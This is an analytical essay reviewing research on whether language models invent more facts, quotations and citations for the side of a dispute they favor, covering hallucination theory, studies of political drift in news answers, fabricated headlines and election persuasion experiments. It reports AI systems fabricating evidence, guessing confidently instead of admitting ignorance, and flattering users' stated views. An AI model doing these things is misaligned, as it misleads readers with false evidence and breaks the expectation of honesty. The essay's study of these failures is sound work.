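# Do language models invent more evidence for conclusions they favor?

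## What the question asks and two ways to answer it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Much of their output is accurate, but the inaccurate parts sound just as confident. These can include a percentage nobody measured, a quotation nobody spoke, or a reference to an article nobody wrote. Most research on these errors counts them. A smaller body of research examines whether a model's errors on a disputed question support both sides equally or mostly one side, and if mostly one, whether it is the side the model tends to take.

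Suppose a columnist asks a model for an op-ed in favor of raising a city's minimum wage. The draft cites a survey of 1,400 restaurant owners, 71% of whom saw staff turnover fall after an earlier increase, but the survey does not exist. A careful editor would catch this, but would still not know whether the model would have invented a survey just as readily for an op-ed against the increase. To find out, someone has to request op-eds on both sides many times, on many topics, and check every claim in them.

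Real cases of invented evidence almost never show what the same system would have produced for the opposite conclusion. The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him; Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, lists this among many similar mishaps. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes discovering AI-invented quotations in his own book, where 26 quotes that had passed five editorial rounds failed scrutiny. Such cases establish that invented evidence gets into print, but without the comparison they can't show whether models invent more of it for conclusions they favor.

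### Confabulation, and why models guess

A confabulation is a specific false or unsupported statement (a fact, figure, quotation or citation) that a model presents as true. An invented citation is called a fabrication. The more common word for both is "hallucination", which also covers other failures, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. Some researchers use it more narrowly than the definition above. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve it for confident errors that remain however the question is reworded, and give another name to errors that some rewording corrects. The wider sense is more useful for the op-ed, since either kind of error misleads the reader. Kim and colleagues also insist on separating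 confident errors from answers that admit doubt. That distinction matters here, so "I am not sure, but turnover may have fallen" is not a confabulation, even if turnover rose.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of why a model would make up a survey instead of leaving it out. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know. The paper's explanation has two parts, one for each broad stage of training.

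In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It gets constantly recurring patterns right, such as spelling or the names of capital cities. But when a birthday appears in only one obituary, the model learns that a date belongs in that position, while no pattern in the rest of the text indicates which date, and 364 of the 365 candidates are false. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like this, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training text occur once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contained no errors.

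That result rests on a more general one, which links writing true statements to recognizing them. Suppose someone used the model's probabilities to sort a test set, half true statements and half random errors, into valid and invalid. The model's rate of false output would be at least twice its error rate on that test, give or take some correction terms. Roughly, this means that a model will sometimes make up surveys if it cannot tell real ones from fake ones.

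This account explains fabricated citations less well. Authors publicize their papers, so most references appear many times in the training text, and the argument from one-off facts would predict few errors. But fabricated references are a prominent problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Post-training, the second stage, turns the base model into an assistant. It includes training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and the model shifts toward the kind they choose. Many post-training methods reduce confabulation, but on this account the problem is how developers score models. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so even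 a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Guessing then scores better than abstaining only above 50% confidence if the penalty is one point, and only above 75% if it is three.

The effect appears in scores on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. By plain accuracy, o4-mini still scored slightly higher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares such guessing to a student bluffing on a written exam. In one of its examples, a model was asked for Kalai's birthday "if you know"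 and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, despite the explicit invitation to abstain.

Human raters may have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so preference training rewards plausible inventions over admissions of ignorance. This plausibly applies to op-eds, which have little room for statements like "I could not find a figure".

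Still, models can decline to guess. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to supply a missing reference. The share of fabricated answers ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share and declined about half the requests, while most of the other models almost never declined.

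A scoring rule that rewards guesses rewards them equally whether they support or oppose the minimum wage. The incentive to guess therefore explains why models confabulate, but any tilt toward one side must come from something else, perhaps from which inventions the model rates as most plausible or from how much real evidence it can reproduce for each side.

### Whose side

A leaning is the side of a question that a model takes consistently when asked neutrally, across rewordings and repeated runs. To measure one, a researcher might ask the minimum-wage question in twenty neutral wordings, run each several times, and count the answers. If nearly all of them support the increase, support is the model's favored side and opposition is its disfavored side. If the answer changes with the wording, the model has no leaning on that question.

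A model's leaning is therefore specific to a question. A general label such as "left-leaning" is a poor substitute, because a model's measured political bias varies with the topic and the testing method.

"Favored" describes a pattern in the answers and doesn't imply that the model wants one side to win. The question resembles a familiar one about people, who are often quicker to accept evidence for what they already believe. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, points out that research on human misinformation relies on motives of this sort, and argues that language models produce falsehoods without belief or intent. A model could still show the same lopsided errors for purely statistical reasons.

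Two other sides are easy to confuse with the favored one. The assigned side is the one the model is prompted to argue, whichever side it favors. The user's side is the one the user holds or seems to hold. Suppose a restaurant owner tells a model that she opposes the wage increase, then asks for a speech supporting it so she can practice her rebuttal. If the model leans toward the increase, its favored side and the assigned side are both "for", while the user's side is "against".

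Suppose the speech contains a fake survey in support of the increase. The model may have invented it because it favors the increase or because it was assigned to argue for it, and one speech can't show which. A second speech, with the assignment reversed, begins to separate the two explanations. The user's opinion could also be responsible. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists training on such judgments as a source of false output. A model that flatters its user may produce false support for a position it would not take if asked neutrally. An experiment on leanings should therefore keep the user's opinion out of the prompt or vary it separately.

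### Two quantities that can disagree

Researchers have measured the tilt in two ways, and much of the apparent conflict in the evidence comes from treating them as one.

One way is to give the model an advocacy task, in which the prompt assigns it a side to argue. A checker (a person or another model) then rates whether each claim is accurate. The error rate by side is the share of claims made for each side that are false or unsupported. Election experiments in which models argued for one candidate or another produce error rates of this kind.

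The other way is to give the model a neutral task, asking for a summary or an answer without assigning a side. The checker then sorts the errors by which side they help. The share that helps each side is the direction of errors. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with questions about news articles.

The two can give opposite answers. In a hypothetical example, a model leans toward side A of some question. In a neutral task, it makes 100 errors that help one side or the other. In an advocacy task, it makes 500 claims for each side.

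| Invented data | Side A (favored) | Side B (disfavored) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral task: errors that help this side | 67 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| Advocacy task: false claims made for this side | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

In the neutral task, where no one assigns the model a side, two-thirds of its errors help A, the conclusion it favors. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the model invents more evidence for what it favors. The advocacy task alone would suggest the reverse, because when a prompt tells the model which side to argue, its claims for B are false twice as often as its claims for A. Both results can be correct for the same model on the same question.

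The two measures also have different denominators. The direction of errors is a share of all errors, so it doesn't account for how many true statements the model made for each side. Suppose the neutral answers contained 2,000 claims, 1,340 helping A and 660 helping B, and exactly 5% of each group were false. The model would then make 67 errors for A and 33 for B, the same split as in the table, even though it was equally accurate about both sides and only made more claims for A. Readers would still see more false support for A than for B, but the split isn't evidence that the model is more error-prone when it makes claims for A.

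The error rate by side has a different weakness, which is that B may have the weaker case. If few true facts support B, any writer who has to fill a page arguing for it will run out of them, and the extra errors may have nothing to do with the model's leaning. We want to measure the preference effect, which is the change in error rate caused by arguing the model's favored side when the strength of each side's case is held constant. A raw comparison of 10% with 20% does not isolate that effect.

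Both measurements also depend on the checker. A checker that is stricter with claims for B will find more errors in them, even if the model made equally many errors on both sides.

### Three views, and where they part

One view is that a model's errors tend to support the conclusions it already favors. On this view, when a model lacks a fact, it writes whatever its training made most probable, and on disputed questions that leans the same way as its answers to neutrally worded questions.

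A rival view is that models make more errors when a prompt assigns them the side they disfavor, because they have fewer true points to offer and invent others instead.

The other view is that errors come from the demand for evidence and have little to do with which conclusion the model favors. On this view, a model asked for statistics and sources will give false ones when there are too few real ones, whichever side the prompt tells it to argue.

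The invented example suggests that the drift view and the disfavored-side view could both be right, each about its own kind of task. But they make opposite predictions about the preference effect. If drift toward the favored side carries over into advocacy, a model should make more errors when arguing for that side than when arguing for an equally well-supported opposing side. If errors come from unfamiliarity with the disfavored side instead, the model should make fewer errors when arguing for the side it favors. The demand view predicts no difference between the sides, but it does predict that asking for more evidence will add errors to both. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) did find that requests for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models, though the experiment did not compare opposing sides of a dispute.

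Two disagreements come before that one. The drift view and the disfavored-side view both require models to have stable leanings, but the demand view does not. It is also unclear whether a leaning has to exist before the model answers. A model that has just committed to an answer might produce false support for it, even if it would have picked the other answer on a different run.

The views also differ about remedies. Grounding means giving the model documents to base its answer on, either supplied directly or found by search. If errors come from a shortage of real evidence, good documents for both sides should shrink the gap in errors between them. If the model's leaning also affects how it reads and reports the documents, some of the gap will remain. Prompts that ask for both sides, or only for accurate claims, provide a similar test. They remove the one-sided assignment and may reduce the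 demand for evidence, but they don't change any leaning the model acquired in training.

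## The case that errors lean toward the model's own side

On the drift view, models fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever their training made most likely. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this could happen. When a question combines several conditions, and the training text mentions one far more often than another, the common condition can override the rare one. Suppose thousands of articles report that staff turnover fell after minimum-wage increases, a handful report that it rose in one particular town, and all of them are accurate. A model may still answer that turnover fell in that town, because "minimum wage" and "turnover" together predict "fell" so strongly that the town's name barely changes the output. Zhang and colleagues found that such errors become more frequent as the imbalance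 between the two conditions grows and as the description of the common condition gets longer. Under the formal definition in a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), overshadowing occurs when two sets of statements share some words, and the words that distinguish the rarer set lose their influence on the output.

This can tilt political errors only if the training text itself is lopsided, and some evidence suggests it is. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that, in three pretraining datasets, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents that came from a left- or right-leaning news outlet. The labels are crude, since an outlet counts as left-leaning if more of its articles lean left than right. Still, the imbalance fits the results of political questionnaires such as those in *The Hidden Bias* (2025), which placed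 every tested model on the left.

If the drift view is right, a model's errors about US politics should lean left, even when it is working from a right-leaning text. The lean should also be strongest where the model is least certain.

### A test on 21,727 news articles

Wang and colleagues tested all of this in July 2026. They used articles from *Qbias* (Haak and Schaer, 2023), a collection of US political news from AllSides, a website that shows left, center and right coverage of the same story side by side. The articles date from 2012 to 2022, and expert annotators had labeled each one as left, center or right.

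For each article, Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about the main point. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B Chat and GPT-4o-mini then answered the question with the article in the prompt. The instructions required a factual answer based on the article and did not mention that the models could say the article contained none, which makes guessing more likely.

Next, the detection model ANAH-v2 compared every sentence of every answer with the article and labeled it supported, unverifiable or contradictory. Wang and colleagues counted the last two as errors. Finally, they classified each error as left or right using DeBERTa-v3, a small language model suited to sorting text, which they had trained on the labeled articles. A version with a "center" option was less reliable, so they dropped that option and excluded center articles from this step. Even a sentence that only got a date wrong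 was therefore classified as left or right.

| Model | Sentences that were errors | Errors classed as left | Errors classed as left when the article leaned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| All four together | – | 67.5% | 63.2% |

The last column shows that when a model strayed from a right-leaning article, it mostly strayed left, even though it had the article to work from. The four models had similar results on this measure, although their error rates differed almost threefold.

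How often the models made errors depended much less on the article's side. The three open models made slightly more errors on left-leaning articles than on right-leaning ones (22.5% against 20.7% for DeepSeek), and GPT-4o-mini made errors equally often on both. Errors were most common on contested subjects, including presidential elections, health care, immigration and gun control.

### Whether uncertainty brings out the lean

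Wang and colleagues also measured how certain the models' next-word predictions were, using entropy averaged over each sentence. Entropy is close to zero when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next word and rises as the probability spreads over many. For a next word with probabilities *p*(*v*), it is −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*).

Erroneous sentences had an average entropy of 0.639, against 0.323 for supported ones. Each additional unit of entropy multiplied the odds of an error by about 40, so the gap between the two averages, about a third of a unit, raises the odds by a factor of about 3.2. This is good evidence that models tend to make things up when they are uncertain, as the guessing account of Kalai and colleagues predicts.

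The evidence on the direction of errors is weaker. Among DeepSeek's errors, each additional unit of entropy multiplied the odds of a "left" label by 2.32, so a more realistic difference of 0.3 units raises the odds by just under 30%. For Llama the factor was 1.47. For Mistral it was 0.71, which would mean that errors lean left less often as uncertainty rises, though the confidence interval (0.50 to 1.02) just includes no effect. GPT-4o-mini's interface provides probabilities for only the five most likely words, too few for a useful estimate.

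Wang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek and Llama have a left-leaning prior that appears when they are uncertain, while Mistral's is present at every level of confidence. They suggest that such a prior would also explain why models in election experiments made more errors when arguing for the right. But if drift counts as a sign of a prior whether or not it rises with uncertainty, the entropy analysis can't be used to test whether a prior exists, and the evidence for one has to come from the 67.5% and 63.2% figures.

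### The missing baseline

Wang and colleagues compared those figures with 50%, which assumes that errors without a political direction would split evenly. But a model can produce an uneven split just by making more claims for one side, as in the hypothetical example of 67 errors to 33. The figures should be compared with the share of *supported* sentences in the same answers that the classifier labeled left, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

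There are reasons to doubt that the baseline share of left-leaning errors would be 50%. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, had several models summarize 20,344 articles on five divisive issues and found a consistent pro-Democratic shift, largest on gun control and health care. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) reports that AI-written news articles were on average to the left of human-written ones, even when the prompt asked for unbiased news. Neither result is specifically about errors. But if ordinary model prose already leans left by these measures, we should expect most errors to lean left even without any extra drift.

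But a different classifier could give the opposite baseline. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had models summarize balanced sets of left, center and right articles. Their classifier rated the output of Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the drift experiment, as 54% right and 39% left. For one of Google's Gemma models, the right-leaning share reached 66%. The tasks differ, so this doesn't refute the leftward drift, but it does mean that nobody can assume the baseline leans left or right without running the same classifier on the supported sentences.

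### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The classifier was also only 74% accurate on articles it had not seen in training. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, was 0.74.

There is a standard correction for this, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for AI checkers in general. Let θ be the true left share, and let *p* be the share that the classifier labels left. Let *a* be the proportion of truly left sentences that it labels left, and *b* the proportion of truly right sentences that it labels right. The "left" pile then contains the left sentences it caught plus the right sentences it mislabeled:

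*p* = *a*θ + (1 − *b*)(1 − θ)

Solving for the true share gives

θ = (*p* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

For errors from right-leaning articles, *p* is 0.632. The result depends heavily on how the classifier's mistakes divide between the two sides.

| Left sentences caught (*a*) | Right sentences caught (*b*) | Corrected left share |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 74% | about 77% |
| 77% | 70% | about 71% |
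| 90% | 58% | about 44% |

Wang and colleagues argue that random classifier errors pull the result toward an even split, so the true drift is probably larger than the measured one. That holds in the first row, where the classifier is equally accurate on both sides. In the last row its average accuracy is still 74%, but it is much better at identifying left sentences than right ones, and the drift disappears. More generally, the corrected share falls to 50% when *a* exceeds *b* by about 26 percentage points.

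The middle row uses the figures from the paper's appendix. The classifier correctly identified 77% of the left-leaning test articles and 70% of the right-leaning ones. If those rates also held for the erroneous sentences, the drift would still be clear after the correction.

It's doubtful that they did. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on a headline plus the text of an article, then applied it to single sentences written by other models. Political classifiers perform badly after such changes. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) trained DeBERTa classifiers on one collection of texts and tested them on others. The average F1 score for the collections with only left and right labels dropped from 80.9 to 49.4 out of 100, roughly what guessing would achieve. The correction formula doesn't help in that case. *Bias and Uncertainty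 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula becomes unstable when *a* + *b* − 1 is small, and that carrying *a* and *b* over from one setting to another assumes that the checker is equally accurate in both.

The published results contain a hint that something like this happened. The classifier labeled 77% of left-leaning test articles "left" and 30% of right-leaning ones, a difference of 47 points. Among the erroneous sentences, it gave that label to roughly 70% of those from left-leaning sources (calculated from the other published percentages) and 63% of those from right-leaning sources, a difference of only about 7 points. On the drift view, this difference is small because the errors come from the model's prior and so have little to do with the article. But the same pattern would appear if single sentences gave the classifier so little to go on that it labeled about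 two-thirds of them "left" whatever their content. People could settle the matter by labeling a few hundred supported and unsupported sentences by hand, without knowing which were which.

### What counted as an error, and who wrote the questions

Many of the "errors" may have been true. According to Volf and Simko's survey of political datasets, the texts in this collection average 66 words, so they are closer to excerpts than to full articles. A model that added a correct detail from the rest of the story, or from general knowledge, would have produced an unverifiable sentence. The 67.5% may therefore reflect correct background information as well as invention.

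Llama wrote all the questions, which may also have slanted the results. Wang and colleagues reply that questions suited to Llama's prior should have made Llama drift the most, but it drifted the least of the four models. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the questions affected Llama differently from the other models, but they could still have had a slight slant that pulled all four the same way.

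Also, no one asked the four models which side they favored in the disputes the articles covered. The assumption that the left is the models' own side therefore rests on other research, even though models' leanings vary by question. A direct test would first measure a model's leaning on each issue, then check whether its errors on that issue favor the same side.

### Invented headlines from left-leaning outlets

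Fabricated citations provide a second kind of evidence. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve statements on US political topics, eight false and four true. They told the models whether each statement was true and asked for headlines that would prove or disprove it, drawn from ten named outlets. Four outlets lean left, three are in the center and three lean right. Each model responded to each statement 160 times.

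Most of the headlines appear to have been inventions. Proma and colleagues searched a news service for every citation that included both an outlet and a headline. They found nothing similar for 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 citations, 1,795 of Claude's 1,805 and 322 of Gemini's 344. (The search returned only ten results at a time, so it may have missed some real articles.)

In their final answers, the models cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN most often, and rarely cited Fox News, the *New York Post* or the *Washington Examiner*. The pattern was clear for GPT-4o mini and Claude but much less clear for Gemini, because 99.4% of its answers named none of the ten outlets.

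This fits the idea that models fill gaps with whatever their training made likely, but an outlet's fame may matter more than its politics. The *New York Times* is an obvious name to put after "according to". The researchers had also fixed in advance which conclusion each answer should support, so the lean was in where the models claimed to have found their evidence, not in which side that evidence supported.

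### Newer systems

The models in both experiments are small or superseded, and nobody seems to have repeated the drift experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest work on current products is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). In February and March 2026, the researchers collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser.

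About 17% of the sentences in an average summary lacked full support in the article, and the rate was nearly the same for left, center and right outlets. Most of these sentences were fairly harmless. A common error was to merge two people's statements and attribute everything to both. In a hand-checked sample of 880 sentences, only nine contained claims with no basis in the article.

Xia and colleagues did not sort the unsupported sentences by side, but they measured the slant of whole summaries. When the summary of a neutral article was slanted, it usually leaned the same way as the outlet. Of the neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. Of those from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. A strong, uniform left-leaning prior should have shifted the summaries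 in both groups to the left.

On some topics, the changes did lean to one side. The browsers made neutral articles about immigration left-leaning 10% of the time and right-leaning 2% of the time, with a similar gap for gender and diversity. On guns and the Middle East, though, they neutralized left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones. If errors follow the same pattern as slant, which remains untested, any lean in the errors would also depend on the topic.

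A more partisan source reports that the errors themselves lean left. *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, August 2026) presents an audit by the advocacy group Just Facts, which wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to elicit falsehoods popular on the left or the right. ChatGPT 5.5 correctly answered 94% of the questions based on right-wing falsehoods but only 75% of those based on left-wing ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps in the same direction. Grok 4.3 had the opposite gap, scoring 73% on the questions based on right-wing falsehoods and 84% on the others.

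Just Facts chose both the questions and the correct answers, and the two sets may not be equally hard. Difficulty alone would not explain why Grok did worse on the set where the other models did better, but only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The group also found 86 cited web addresses that showed no sign of ever having existed. It did not report which side those citations supported, so the audit is more useful for learning which falsehoods models repeat than which evidence they invent.

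If drift comes from training, its direction should differ between models trained differently, and some evidence from outside US politics suggests that it does. NIST, the US standards agency, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when the prompt is in Chinese than when it is in English, though those answers may be accurate. NIST counted false claims, but only those that favored the Chinese government. Showing that DeepSeek's errors lean that way overall would also require counting the false claims its models make against that government.

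## The case that errors pile up on the side the model disfavors

The models in the drift experiment answered neutral questions. The disfavored-side view starts instead with prompts that tell a model which side to argue, so the model has to produce material for that side whether or not it has any.

Suppose a model favors raising the minimum wage and can recall thirty real findings that support an increase but only eight that count against one. If a user asks for ten findings on each side, the model can fill the first list with real findings but is two short on the second. Kalai and colleagues argue that training rewards guessing over leaving a gap, so the model may well invent the last two. Its error rate would then be zero for the favored side and 20% for the disfavored side.

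The leaning itself has no effect in this example, so the view also relies on the assumption that leanings and shortages usually go together. If the training text contains more and better arguments for one side, the model will tend to take that side when asked neutrally and also have more true things to say for it. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that political persuasion by AI can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'".

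### Three elections and a ballot question

Vargiu and Nai were commenting on a set of experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with an AI system in late August and early September 2024. Each participant first named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in choosing a president and explained their views on it. The system then argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, chosen at random, over several messages. The system was GPT-4o with a web search tool, and the researchers prompted it to be positive, respectful and "fact-based".

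Afterwards, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, which could look things up online, scored each message from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around those countries' 2025 elections, and another on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs. In the Massachusetts experiment, a chatbot argued for or against the measure with 350 people, while a comparison group of 151 heard the case for preferring cats to dogs.

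| Contest | Lower-scoring side | Gap in average accuracy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | Trump (against Harris) | 22.5 |
| Polish presidential election | Nawrocki (against Trzaskowski) | 6.3 |
| Canadian federal election | Poilievre (against Carney) | about 2.2 |
| Massachusetts psychedelics question | No clear difference | 1.0 |

In all three elections, messages for the candidate further to the right were less accurate. The Canadian figure is an average calculated from the published regression, which gives gaps of 2.9 points for GPT, 2.2 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Llama. Another regression gives 4.7 points, but it includes conversations in which the chatbot had to avoid facts. In Poland, the gap was 7.6 points for GPT and 5.0 for DeepSeek.

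Vargiu and Nai write that claims for right-leaning candidates were "substantially more inaccurate" across countries. That is fair for the American result but overstates the Canadian one, where messages averaged around 80 and the gap was about two points.

Political leaning alone doesn't easily explain why the gap was ten times as large for Trump as for Poilievre. If models just knew fewer good arguments for conservative candidates, we would expect the two gaps to be closer in size. The experiments used different models and prompts, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but something about these particular candidates, or about what people have written about them, probably matters too.

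In Massachusetts, the two sides' accuracy differed by 0.98 points (p = .298), and a gap of more than about three points is unlikely given the 95% confidence interval. The median message scored 90, even though this prompt never mentioned facts. So telling a model to argue a side doesn't by itself create a gap.

### Twelve other models

*Nature* also published the referees' reports and the replies to them, under the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee said that some models may be more prone to misinformation than others, and asked for a thorough comparison. The election was over, so Lin and colleagues couldn't repeat the conversations with new models. Instead, they had twelve other models write the opening message from the prompts for 400 of the original participants. The twelve included GPT-4o on its own, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, several versions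 of Llama, and Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Pro-Trump messages again scored lower across the models, this time by an average of 48.7 points. Average overall accuracy ranged from 38 for Llama 3.3 70B to 62 for Qwen2.5 72B. The opening messages of the original system, which could search the web, averaged 66.

This rules out a quirk of one system. But it is weaker evidence than twelve separate confirmations, because the models learned from much of the same internet text and the same checker scored them all. It also doesn't show which of the possible causes is responsible, since a shortage of true evidence, a supply of partisan falsehoods and a shared leaning would each push all twelve models in the same direction. All twelve were available by February 2025, so the gap may be much larger or smaller in the systems people use now.

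### The gap shrank as the conversation went on

Lin and colleagues also fitted a regression to the accuracy of successive messages in the US conversations. The table shows the accuracy it predicts for each message, averaged over conversations about policy and about personal qualities.

| Chatbot's message | Pro-Harris accuracy | Pro-Trump accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88 | 53 | 35 |
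| Second | 89 | 63 | 26 |
| Third | 90 | 73 | 17 |
| Fourth | 92 | 83 | 9 |

The table's figures are points on a fitted straight line, not measured averages. The line puts the average opening message at about 71, but the measured average was 66, so accuracy probably rose more sharply after the first message than the table suggests. The opening gap of about 35 points is the one to compare with the 48.7 points for the other twelve models, because they wrote only opening messages.

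For someone who asks for a single op-ed, the first message is the closest comparison, and there the gap was at its widest.

The trend is a problem for the simplest form of the disfavored-side view. In the minimum-wage example, the model uses up its eight real findings and then starts inventing others. If the same thing had happened here, the pro-Trump messages should have become less accurate as the true claims ran out. Instead, they became about 30 points more accurate. The pro-Harris messages improved by only about 4 points, but they started at 88 and had little room to rise.

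The view could still be right if later messages made fewer risky claims. Some of the scored examples that Lin and colleagues published suggest how that might happen. One pro-Trump message scored 95, but most of it explained a proposed tax on the unrealized gains of very wealthy households, and it mentioned Trump only near the end. Another, which scored 90, conceded that Trump's legal troubles had "cast a shadow" and then moved on to whether people can trust elections in general. A model that barely argues for its side has few opportunities to invent evidence for it. This is only a guess, because the published examples don't show where in a conversation each message came.

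Someone with the full transcripts could test this by counting the factual claims in each message. The researchers did not make the transcripts public, because other people could use them to train more persuasive models, but they do consider individual requests for access.

### Whether the checker was fair

One objection is that the checker may have scored pro-Trump messages too harshly. Lin and colleagues tested the checking procedure in two ways.

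First, they compared Perplexity's ratings with those of three professional fact-checkers on 207 online articles that Facebook's software had flagged for review. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the professionals' average rating, while the professionals' ratings had a correlation of only 0.62 with each other. That comparison makes the model look better than it should, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. A fairer figure is the model's average correlation with the individual fact-checkers, which was 0.69, still slightly higher than 0.62.

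In the same test, the model did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. On the 114 articles they agreed on, it would rate a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen one from the rest about 97% of the time. On the 93 they disagreed on, the figure was 79%. Campaign messages are probably more like the second group.

This evidence has two gaps. Sonar Pro rated the articles, but a different Perplexity model, Sonar Huge, scored the US election messages. A high correlation also doesn't rule out political bias, because a checker could rank articles much as professionals do and still score every conservative one ten points too low.

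The second test addresses bias more directly. Lin and colleagues showed 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans a set of 80 statements from the US experiment, along with the checker's evaluation of each, and asked how much they agreed with the evaluations. About 20 people rated each evaluation, and average agreement was above the midpoint of the scale for all 80. Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in the checker cannot explain the gap.

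That goes a little too far, because the participants had already read the verdict and its reasons, and it is easier to agree with a verdict than to reach it independently. On the six-point scale, whose midpoint is 3.5, average agreement was 4.37, and the lowest-rated evaluation got 3.63. A combined average can also hide a party split. If Democrats gave an evaluation a 5 and Republicans gave it a 3, the average would still be 4. A stronger test would have people from both parties rate the statements themselves, without seeing the checker's verdict.

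Still, a general bias against the right would not explain the whole pattern well, since it should have produced large gaps in Canada and Poland too. The bias would have to be mostly about Trump, which is possible because a checker that searches the web for Trump will find a lot of criticism.

### What the scores measure

Another worry, based on the checker's written explanations, is that it was often scoring balance as well as accuracy. One pro-Trump message defended school choice with the story of Diana Reyes, a mother in Las Vegas whose son attended a private school through a voucher program. The checker gave it 20 out of 100, partly because it was one-sided and left out criticisms of vouchers. The checker's explanation doesn't cover whether Reyes exists or whether her son got a voucher, which are the first things to check when looking for invented evidence.

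Pro-Harris messages lost points in the same way. One that praised Harris's transparency scored 0, with the explanation that it was subjective and heavily biased. But other low scores were for factual errors, such as the claim that Harris supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped by 2024. So a 22.5-point gap doesn't mean 22.5% more of the pro-Trump claims were false, and nobody can tell from the scores how many of the errors were inventions.

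A referee raised a version of this problem during the peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The referee asked whether a chatbot's argument that Trump was competent because he managed the pandemic well is a factual claim or a subjective argument that no one can fact-check. The researchers replied with more examples and argued that such judgments rest on factual claims that were inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such". One of their examples credited Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs with substantial economic growth. The checker gave it 25, mainly because much of that growth continued a trend from the Obama years. Some economists would score that claim much higher.

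Soft claims about character seem to account for a small part of the gap, since most of it remains in conversations about policy. In the regression, the estimated opening gap was about 38 points when the topic was a personal quality and about 31 when it was a policy. The gap was also wider for personal qualities in the twelve other models, by about 9 points.

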